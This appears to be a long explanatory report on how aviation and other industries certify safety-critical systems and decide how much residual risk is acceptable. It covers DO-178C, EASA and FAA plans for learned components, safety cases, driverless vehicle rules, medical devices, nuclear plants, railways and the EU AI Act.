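The rule also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. If both pumps draw their fluid through one pipe, the design is unacceptable even if the maker calculates that the pipe will burst only once in ten billion hours. Nobody has ten billion hours of experience with the pipe, so the figure depends on assumptions about corrosion and vibration. A mistake in one of those assumptions could make the figure wrong by a factor of thousands.

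Hidden failures can also spoil the calculation. Suppose mechanics check the second pump only every 1,000 hours. If it fails between checks, it stays broken for about 500 hours on average, so the chance that it is already broken at any moment is about 10⁻⁵ × 500, or 0.005. The aircraft then loses both pumps at a rate of

10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour,

which is 50 times the limit. In 2024 the FAA revised the rule to deal with this. If two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability of the hidden failure must now be no higher than one in 1,000.

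### Where one in a billion comes from

EASA's guidance to the rule derives the figure in a single paragraph. Past experience suggested about one serious accident in every million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and about a tenth of those accidents were due to the aircraft's systems. Regulators thought it reasonable that new aircraft should do no worse, so they allowed

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷

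serious accidents an hour from all systems together. A manufacturer could check that total only after analysing every system on the aircraft. To give the designer of each system a separate target, the regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

Regulators call the assumption of 100 conditions arbitrary in their guidance. A modern airliner may have more, and the accident rate in the first step is decades old. The resulting figure therefore reflects how much risk regulators chose to accept. For small single-engined aircraft, for example, the FAA has accepted one catastrophic failure in a million hours.

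The limit is also less strict than it sounds. According to the guidance, a catastrophic failure condition that meets the limit is not expected to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. But if all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about ten catastrophic accidents. The real total should be far lower, because designers leave margins and many conditions are much rarer than the rule requires.

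### Why software gets a grade instead of a number

A fault tree needs a failure rate for every part. Manufacturers can measure that rate for a pump, but no feasible test can confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours for software. In guidance from 1988, the FAA accepted that nobody could feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors left in a program after development.

Regulators look at how carefully the maker developed the software. The main standard is DO-178C, which an international committee completed in 2011. It assigns each program an assurance level based on the worst failure condition the program could contribute to. Each level has a list of objectives that developers must show they have met, and for some of these, someone other than the author of the work must do the checking.

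| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | Of these, checked independently | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | each condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | both outcomes of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | each statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | no set amount of code |

Level E, for software that cannot affect safety, has no objectives. At level D, developers test the finished program against its main requirements and strictly control versions, but nobody has to review the source code. Level C adds detailed requirements for the parts of the program, and reviewers compare the code with them. Levels B and A mainly add independent checking and more thorough tests.

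To illustrate the last column, suppose a program warns the pilots if the aircraft is low and either its wheels or its flaps are up. A single test in which the warning sounds may run every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which the warning stays silent. For level A, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result on its own, which takes four tests.

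| Low | Wheels up | Flaps up | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first and second rows differ only in height, the first and third only in the wheels, and the third and fourth only in the flaps. Testing every combination would take eight tests here and 1,024 for a decision with ten conditions. The level A method can require as few as eleven tests for the larger decision.

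Testers write tests from the requirements and only then measure how much of the code those tests ran. They also have to test abnormal conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among them.

DO-178C says that safety engineers may not use a software level as they would a hardware failure rate. Fault-tree calculations therefore cover only hardware, and engineers check separately that each program's level is high enough. The guidance for whole systems also lets a maker use two independently developed components at level B in place of one at level A. The maker must justify the claim that the two are independent, which Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests is difficult for programs written from the same specification.

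### Does a careful process make failures rare?

Critics object that meeting the objectives of DO-178C doesn't establish a failure rate. Each objective is sensible, but no data show that a program that meets all 71 will fail less than once in a billion hours. It is also unclear whether level A software contains fewer faults than level B software. British analysts examined the software of the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, after it had passed through an earlier version of the DO-178 process, and they reported no discernible difference between the two levels.

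The computer scientist John Rushby has suggested a reason why the process might work anyway. A program without dangerous faults never fails dangerously, however long it runs, so

P(no dangerous failure, ever) ≥ P(no dangerous faults).

If a process has a 90 per cent chance of producing a program without dangerous faults, that program has at least a 90 per cent chance of lasting the fleet's lifetime of 100 million hours without a dangerous failure. A component that fails on average once in a billion hours has about the same chance, e^(−0.1), of surviving those 100 million hours. A 90 per cent chance that a careful process succeeds is much easier to believe than a direct claim that the program fails only once in a billion hours.

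The 90 per cent figure still needs to be justified. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for track records, eight similar projects would be enough to justify it if all eight programs were free of dangerous faults. But an observer can see only that a program has not failed yet, not that it is free of such faults. An aircraft also carries many programs, so each has to do better than 90 per cent.

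Defenders of the process reply with aviation's service record. Airliners have relied on software to interpret the pilots' commands since the Airbus A320 entered service in 1988, and they say investigators have never traced a fatal airliner crash to level A code that failed to meet its requirements. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year. If they have accumulated a billion hours without such a crash, the rule for failure-free tests puts the average rate below three in a billion hours for all the software on board, well within the 100 in a billion that regulators allow for all systems together.

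This is strong evidence, but only about a narrow kind of failure. It excludes cases where software meets its requirements but the requirements are wrong, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It also averages over many programs, most of them cautious revisions of earlier ones, and it cannot separate the effect of DO-178C from the effects of trained pilots, backup systems and engineers who report their mistakes.

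Qantas Flight 72 shows how long a fault can stay hidden in such software. In October 2008 the Airbus A330 twice pitched down over Western Australia without a command from the pilots, injuring more than 100 people. One of the aircraft's three air-data units had been sending short bursts of false readings. The flight-control software filtered out single bursts, but two bursts 1.2 seconds apart could get through. Australian investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million hours of flying by A330s and A340s. That rate is compatible with the limit for hazardous failures, but any test programme would probably have missed the fault.

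Neither defence applies well to learned components, which have hardly any service record in aircraft. Rushby's argument depends on a real chance that the program has no dangerous faults, but the makers of an image-recognition network already know that it sometimes gives wrong answers.

### EASA's plan for learned components

In a paper for an Asia-Pacific regulators' conference, EASA (2026) described four levels of AI system, based on how much the system does without a person. The blog essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) explains how the agency's latest draft guidance subdivides these levels.

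| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A, 1B | Improves what a person perceives (1A) or helps choose an action (1B) | Makes every decision |
| 2A, 2B | Acts by itself to help with a person's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Oversees it and can override it |
| 3A, 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted (3A) or takes no part (3B) |

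These levels are separate from the grades A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause. A level 1 system that only advises the pilot could still need a high grade if bad advice could lead to a crash.

EASA's plan centres on *learning assurance*. The agency's definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, covers the planned activities used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, cope with new data and tolerate disturbances.

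EASA developed the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes camera systems for aircraft. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. According to EASA, its joint report with Daedalean introduced a W-shaped version, with a second V for the learning. For a network that looks for other aircraft in camera images, the steps would be roughly these:

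1. Engineers state how well the network must perform and in what conditions, such as daylight and a certain range of heights.
2. They decide what the pictures must include, collect and label them, and check them for gaps and wrong labels. They keep some of them out of training.
3. They train the network and freeze it.
4. They test the frozen network on the pictures they kept back and measure how it responds to disturbances.
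5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check that its behaviour has not changed.
6. They install it and test the whole system against the original requirements.

The fifth step is necessary because developers train networks on powerful machines with software that is often unsuitable for aircraft. The aircraft's computer may round numbers differently or need a compressed version of the network. If that computer later changes, the maker must work out which evidence to produce again.

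Reviewers cannot trace a network's weights back to requirements. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA treats the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is declared to work, as a "proxy" for this tracing. The maker shows that the network was working within those conditions when it produced an output. This is much weaker than tracing, because a network can still be wrong within its declared conditions.

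EASA limits the consequences of failure by restricting which neural networks it will accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first consider only networks that learn offline from labelled examples and do not need design assurance level A or B. A maker cannot get a lower level for a network just by making it a small part of a larger system.

The limit to level C makes sense for a reason that has nothing to do with process. Level C corresponds to major failures, which the rule allows once in 100,000 hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence takes about

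3 / 10⁻⁵ = 300,000 hours

without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year could complete in one year. For a catastrophic failure, the equivalent figure was 3 billion hours. At level C and below, a maker can therefore check the promised performance directly, provided the test flights resemble later use.

### From guidance to rules

EASA's concept papers on AI are not binding, but the agency reported in its 2023 AI plan that it had applied them to individual projects through special conditions. In November 2025 it proposed formal rules, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The Act is a general law, and aviation rules must take account of its requirements for high-risk systems.

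AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA's proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The proposal deals with systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that by September 2026 EASA had not yet published its responses to public comments. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation.

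In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its third concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds level 3 systems and two techniques that earlier issues left out. These are reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored facts and rules. For systems that no person watches, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes an independent "operational oversight system", similar to a runtime monitor, that takes over the supervisor's role.

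Section 25.1309 considers the harm a system does when it fails, but not the accidents it prevents. The same essay describes a proposal in the draft to change this. A system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one grade lower, unless its failure could be catastrophic. This seems fair for a device that warns pilots of aircraft they would otherwise miss, if a missed warning leaves them roughly as safe as they were without the device. But pilots who trust it may look out of the window less, so a missed warning could leave them less safe. The maker would have to show that the benefit outweighs this effect, but the lower grade would require less evidence about how well the device works.

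### The draft standard

Both regulators accept a single standard for conventional software. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, has been working on an equivalent for machine learning since 2019. The new standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The draft follows the W-shaped process and has much the same limits as EASA's guidance. It covers only networks that learn offline from labelled examples, and only level C or below. According to the committee's presentation to the FAA (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), a maker cannot use the standard if its hazard analysis requires a higher level. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors. The omission of human factors matters because many of the first systems will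 only advise a pilot, so their safety depends partly on how pilots respond.

According to the presentation, a deployed model is software and is therefore "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The presentation also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". These statements are consistent only if a model counts as correct when its errors stay below an agreed rate. A wrong output from conventional software reveals a defect that should be corrected, whereas the requirements for a learned component allow some wrong outputs. Assurance of a learned component therefore depends on a measured error rate, a dependence that DO-178C avoids.

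The standard, ED-324, is late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026 the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Tan (2026) also calls it a draft in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a preprint from the same month. The committee plans a second issue to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B.

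### The FAA's route and Collins's altitude adviser

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Under its 2024 plan for AI safety, the first approvals will cover only "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, and not "learning" systems, which continue to change in use. If an applicant proposes something that existing methods don't cover, the FAA and the applicant use a document called an *issue paper* to settle what evidence is needed.

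The best-documented case is a system from Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, that suggests the best cruising altitude. A conventional program can calculate this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins used a small neural network instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say the company deliberately chose a low-risk application. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D.

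Collins described the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and procedure to the FAA, and provided test results for the trained model. The two then agreed on a way to show compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. The FAA did not relax its usual requirements for Collins just because the network was one part of a larger program.

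The agreement shows that a neural network can fit into the existing system, but it is less informative about harder cases. Engineers can check this network's answers against a conventional calculation, as they can with ACAS Xu, whereas nobody has a formula for finding a distant aircraft in a picture. Level D also requires so little knowledge of a program's internal structure that the difficulty of interpreting a network's weights hardly matters. An approved issue paper settles how a company may show that its product complies, but does not approve the product.

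### The process or the trained model

The FAA has objected that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model and too little on the model that ends up in the aircraft. In meetings with industry it described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and then support with evidence. As Bezzecchi and colleagues list them, they are:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones in its data;
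- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
- how large an error to expect in use;
- how much statistical confidence its outputs deserve;
- how much a small change in the input alters the output;
- whether the data cover all the valid inputs.

An earlier initiative with FAA funding took a similar approach. Tan describes its result, the Overarching Properties, as three properties of a finished product: intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means the makers have understood what the product should do, correctness means the product does it, and innocuity means anything else it does is harmless. The report that defines these properties is not official guidance. Innocuity would be the hardest to show for a neural network, because engineers usually cannot list what else it has learned.

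The FAA's objection is sound because a company can follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a poor network. DO-178C has always had the same weakness, but measurement is a more realistic alternative for a level C component than for a level A one.

However, measurements of the finished model are reliable only if the test data are representative. Suppose a company tests its traffic detector on 100,000 pictures, almost none of which show a white glider against snow. The expected error may look very low, and no further analysis of the network will reveal that the pictures were unrepresentative. To discover this, a reviewer has to examine the process behind the data, including where the pictures came from and who decided what they should include.

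In practice each regulator asks for some of both. EASA wants performance tests on independent data, and Collins had to describe its training procedure to the FAA. The difference still matters to manufacturers because an aircraft sold on both sides of the Atlantic needs both approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated work could make the technology too expensive to introduce. In 2026 the two agencies agreed to harmonise how they approve advanced aviation technologies, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026), although that account does not mention AI.

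### The first approvals

For several years the leading candidate for a first approval has been Daedalean's traffic detector, which is meant to help a pilot flying alone in a small aircraft. It uses a neural network to search camera images for anything from birds to helicopters. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that the company expected certification by early 2025. In June 2025, AIN's promotional article *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* described the work as still in progress with both regulators. Daedalean was aiming for level C, with one version for aeroplanes and another for helicopters.

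In October 2025, AOPA, an American pilots' association, wrote that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year.

The first certified AI system may have been a different kind of product. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the agency's earliest AI applications might be systems that warn pilots when they are about to run off the end of a runway, followed by traffic detection. In July 2026, Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* announced European certification of such a warning system for Embraer's E2 airliners. But manufacturers have built runway-overrun warnings with conventional software for years, and it has not been established whether Embraer's system contains a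 learned component.

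## How do other industries decide how much risk may remain?

Aviation limits each catastrophic failure condition to about one occurrence per billion flight hours. Few other industries apply a single number so widely. Most start from a general rule for deciding when a risk is low enough, and the same machine can be acceptable under one rule but not under another.

### Four rules

Britain usually requires a risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. Whoever creates a risk has to keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes the test from a court case about whether a coal company should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. According to HSE, the judges held that one has to weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it.

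HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) adds two boundaries. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, the regulator seldom asks for further reductions. Between these boundaries, people may tolerate the risk for some benefit, provided it is as low as reasonably practicable. To compare costs with lives, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001.

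French railways have a rule called GAMAB, short for "globalement au moins aussi bon" ("at least as good overall"). Under this rule, a new system must pose no more risk than a comparable system that people already accept.

A European railway standard sets a cap on risk based on natural mortality. It starts from the death rate at about age ten, when people are least likely to die. Any one technical system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, because people are exposed to several systems. Using recent German figures, *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) puts the cap at 2.5 deaths per million people a year. The cap was about four times as high with mortality rates from the 1980s, and it has become stricter because fewer children die.

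For driverless cars, the most popular rule is a *positive risk balance*, which requires the car to cause less harm than human drivers. A German government ethics commission adopted it in 2017. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a stricter comparison, with a human driving a state-of-the-art vehicle.

### One shuttle, four answers

Suppose a town wants to replace its 100 minibuses with driverless shuttles. The shuttles would carry 20,000 regular passengers, each travelling 4,000 kilometres a year. In this invented example, they would kill two in every million regular passengers a year, compared with one for the present minibuses and 12 for private cars over the same distance.

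| Rule | Limit, in deaths per million regular passengers a year | Result for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | 100, and lower wherever a reasonable measure exists | fails until the operator adds a sensor |
| At least as safe as the existing system | 1 (the minibuses) | fails |
| Cap relative to natural mortality | 2.5 | passes |
| Safer than a human driver | 12 (private cars) | passes |

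The first result depends on what else the operator could do to reduce the risk. Over ten years the shuttles would kill 0.4 passengers on average. If an extra sensor on each shuttle would prevent a quarter of those deaths, it would save 0.1 lives, worth £100,000 at HSE's value. At £1,500 each, the sensors would cost £150,000. This is more than the benefit but not grossly disproportionate to it, so under HSE's approach the operator should fit them. At £50,000 each, it could decline to fit them. The sensors would reduce the risk to 1.5 in a million, which is still higher than the risk on the minibuses.

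The results also depend on choices within each rule. A passenger who travels twice as far has a risk of four in a million, which is above the mortality cap. The minibuses also have human drivers, so an opponent of the shuttle could use them as the human benchmark. The shuttle would then fail the last rule.

Pedestrians complicate the comparison further. Suppose the minibuses kill two pedestrians every ten years and the shuttles would kill one. With passenger deaths included, the ten-year totals are 2.2 for the minibuses and 1.4 for the shuttles. The shuttles would therefore be safer overall but would double the risk to their passengers.

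Junietz and colleagues set a separate risk limit for people outside the vehicle. Studies of attitudes to risk suggest that people accept far more danger from an activity they choose than from one that others impose on them. They therefore allow about 8.6 deaths a year per million users of an automated car on German motorways, but only 0.25 per million passers-by from all such cars together. One pedestrian death every ten years in a town of 200,000 people is 0.5 per million a year, so the shuttles would exceed the limit for passers-by even though they halve the number of pedestrians killed.

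Junietz and colleagues deliberately leave out that benefit because they expect people to recognise it only once accident statistics make it undeniable. They may be right about public opinion, but this seems a poor reason to keep the more dangerous minibuses. One useful feature of the limit is that it becomes stricter for each vehicle as the fleet grows.

All of this assumes that the town knows how dangerous the shuttles will be. To confirm the figure of 0.04 passenger deaths a year with 95 per cent confidence, the whole fleet would have to run for

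3 / 0.04 = 75 years

without a passenger dying. The town would have to estimate the risk from simulated situations instead, and a missing situation or a wrong frequency could easily change the answer by more than the small differences in the table.

HSE says its upper limits on risk are rarely the deciding factor, because most industries keep risk well below them and public concern often matters more. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, for example, Britain began licensing providers of adventure activities, although the historical risk was low.

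### The safety case

Even when a rule sets how low the risk must be, somebody has to argue that a particular system meets it. In many industries, this argument is made in a *safety case*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two.

The main claim in a very small safety case might be that the shuttle is acceptably unlikely to hit a pedestrian on the route to the hospital at speeds of up to 25 km/h. Three smaller claims support this one.

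| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shuttle detects pedestrians 20 metres away, with at most one miss in 10,000 | 30,000 test encounters without a miss |
| It can stop within 20 metres | Brake tests on a wet road, in which it stopped in 12 metres |
| The tests resemble the route | A survey of the route |

The argument is that a shuttle that can detect a pedestrian 20 metres away and stop within 12 metres will hit that person only if it fails to detect them.

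A reviewer can now look for gaps. The survey may show that people step out from between parked cars only five metres ahead of the shuttle, too close for it to stop in time. The operator could ask the town to ban parking there, or slow the shuttle to 10 km/h, at which it can stop in less than three metres. If none of the 30,000 encounters took place in snow, the operator could test the shuttle in snow or keep it in the depot when it snows. These gaps might be hard to notice in separate test reports.

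A safety case can also lead people to believe wrongly that a system is safe. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful one would have revealed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. When the contractor presented its work as finished, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still unresolved.

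Nancy Leveson made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that most writing on safety cases is opinion and advice, with hardly any data on whether safety cases work.

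Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby suggest a method called Assurance 2.0, in which engineers must list and answer *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false. The parked cars and the snow would be defeaters in the shuttle's safety case. Assurance 2.0 is a good reply to Leveson as long as somebody has an incentive to find the defeaters, but an employee whose bonus depends on the launch date may list only those that are easy to answer.

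Machine learning adds other problems. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and predictable behaviour, whereas developers discover much of what an AI system can do only after training it. The system's owner may also have no control over changes that an outside supplier makes to the model. Evaluators often compare the system with people or older software that nobody certified, so a finding of "no worse" may be weak evidence that the system is safe.

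Lee and colleagues propose standard templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and want to link them to measurements from the running system. This link could alert the operator if the shuttle started missing more pedestrians after an update. The templates are less convincing as an answer to the Nimrod problem, because a form with a box for every kind of evidence is easy to fill in without thinking. Their example is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so it doesn't show how well the templates work where an error could kill someone.

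### Cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a driverless taxi without a permanent steering wheel or pedals. Tesla told NHTSA that the car complied with every applicable federal safety standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had reached that conclusion, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

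One federal standard requires a foot control to operate the brakes, and the Cybercab has none. A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions, which it had to answer under oath. Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that one question was whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline but marked its whole response confidential. NHTSA has not said that the car breaks any standard, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*.

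The dispute may not last, because NHTSA plans to drop the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, and it is rewriting several other standards. The existing standards remain in force until it finishes. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) observed that Tesla and the government both want to remove these barriers but may disagree about how quickly.

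The standards in dispute cover things like brake controls, mirrors and turn signals. A car could meet all of them and still have software that drives badly.

In Europe, an authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules for automated cars. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive until they ask a person to take over, and an EU regulation of 2022 covers cars that need no driver. Both forbid "unreasonable risk", which they define as more risk than a competent and careful human driver would pose. Under the UN regulation, the system is expected to avoid only collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so others may still happen.

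The EU regulation also gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an example of a numerical target. At an average of 40 km/h, that is one death per 400 million kilometres. A maker would need 30 million hours without a death to confirm that rate under the rule for failure-free tests, so approval has to rest mostly on other evidence.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a standard of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", who are safer than the average driver. But accident statistics cover all drivers together, so someone has to model the careful ones, as Waymo did after the crash in Santa Monica.

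German law shows what can happen when a rule ignores residual risk. One part requires automated cars to be as safe as human drivers, and another requires them to be safer. A third requires the authority to withdraw a permit if it cannot rule out hazards to life and limb. Nolte and colleagues point out that, read literally, this would prohibit automated cars altogether.

Regulators and engineers also rely on three technical standards, which cover different parts of the problem.

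| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and their software | The camera stops sending pictures |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards when everything works as designed, but the design or its performance is inadequate | The network misses a man in a dark coat |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives itself | The argument that the car is safe despite both |

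ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily people could avoid it. In a driverless car, nobody inside can do much to avoid harm. A manufacturer could fully comply with this standard and still sell a car whose network often misses pedestrians. ISO 21448 covers such failures, but their risk is harder to estimate. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that automated cars may behave differently from human drivers, so data about human driving may not describe the situations automated cars will meet.

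The UL 4600 standard doesn't set a maximum death rate. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), the thinking behind such standards is that "safe enough" is an argument and not just a number. This gives makers of unusual vehicles some freedom, but a reviewer has to decide how good the argument must be.

### Medical devices

Medical regulators accept a risk if the expected benefit to patients outweighs it. Suppose a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans helps doctors save six patients in every 10,000, but one other patient dies because a doctor trusts the program when it misses a bleed. A regulator could reasonably approve it. The person at risk stands to benefit, which isn't true of a pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi. But the patients who die may differ from the ones the program saves. If the program works badly on children, for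 instance, doctors should not use it on them, but a good average across all patients would hide the problem.

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market after the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which resembles the French railway rule. Small losses can build up along a chain of such comparisons. If each new program may detect one percentage point fewer bleeds than the last, a detection rate of 95 per cent can fall to 90 after five generations, although every comparison looked acceptable.

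Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve some changes to a device in advance. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* that describes the changes, how it will test them, and what risks they might bring. For the brain-scan program, the plan might allow retraining on scans from a new brand of scanner, provided the new version still detects at least 95 per cent of bleeds in a test set. Extending the program to detect tumours would need a new application.

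This is one of the few certification schemes that assumes the makers of a learned model will keep changing it. It still relies on the tests in the plan, which become less informative if the company reuses them for many versions.

### Nuclear plants and railways

Nuclear regulators are unusually cautious about software. An international standard for nuclear plants, IEC 61226, suggests claiming no better than about one failure in 10,000 demands for a single system that contains software, even if its developers followed the strictest methods. With this limit, regulators don't have to argue about claims that nobody can check.

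The cap forces designers to add something different. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown once a year, and its regulator will accept a failed shutdown only once in ten million years. The software can supply a factor of 10,000 at most. A second system has to work in all but one in 1,000 of the cases in which the software has failed:

1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ a year.

At Sizewell B, the simpler second shutdown system serves this purpose. The same approach would suit a learned pedestrian detector. A regulator could assume that the detector misses at least, say, one pedestrian in 1,000, however well it does in tests, and require the rest of the car to provide the remaining safety.

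HSE's general limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers first appeared in a document about nuclear power stations. A later edition, published by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, explains that the limits are not exactly the same for every industry because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

European railways have three ways to show that the risk from a change is acceptable. Engineers can follow an established code of practice, compare the new system with a similar one already in use, or, if neither is possible, estimate the risk explicitly. For purely technical failures that could kill many people, EU rules then set a limit of one per billion operating hours, the same figure as in aviation. A decision by the European Commission also aims to ensure that no member state's railways become less safe.

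The comparison works well for a new signalling system, because the old one has a long record. A camera that detects people on the track replaces a driver's eyes rather than an older system, so the railway would first have to measure how often drivers overlook somebody.

Many railways use a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and probability on the other, whose coloured squares show whether a risk is acceptable. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) points out that the users choose the values on the axes. A company can turn a red square yellow by moving the boundary of "unlikely" from once in 100 years to once in ten, without changing anything on the track.

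### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act sets a rule on residual risk that applies across industries. The provider of a high-risk AI system must identify the hazards, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and ensure that the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand.

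The Act doesn't set a maximum risk or choose among the four rules, so two companies could judge the same shuttle differently and both claim to have followed Article 9. It mostly doesn't apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft, because their own regulations are supposed to take its requirements into account, but it can apply directly to medical devices.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as safety components of power and water supplies, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

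### Should imperfect cars go on the road early?

The rules described so far concern whether a system is safe enough today. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND study, by Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In nearly all of the many futures they modelled, early introduction saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands. The modelled cars prevented some deaths from the beginning, and experience on the road helped them improve sooner.

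The history of aviation gives this argument some support. Junietz and colleagues cite Airbus figures on four generations of airliners. Each new generation began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate of all after five to ten years. The overall rate did not rise, because there were few new aircraft at first.

The argument is strong if the cars are 10 per cent safer. But Kalra and Paddock had calculated that it would take 11 billion miles to demonstrate even a 20 per cent reduction in deaths, so a regulator could not establish a 10 per cent improvement before allowing the cars. Suppose a fleet drives 10 billion miles a year, over which human drivers would kill about 109 people. If the cars are 10 per cent safer, they save about 11 lives a year. If the regulator is mistaken and they are 50 per cent more dangerous, they cause about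 55 extra deaths a year. With a fleet that size, the regulator would discover the mistake within a year or so, but only after those extra deaths had occurred.

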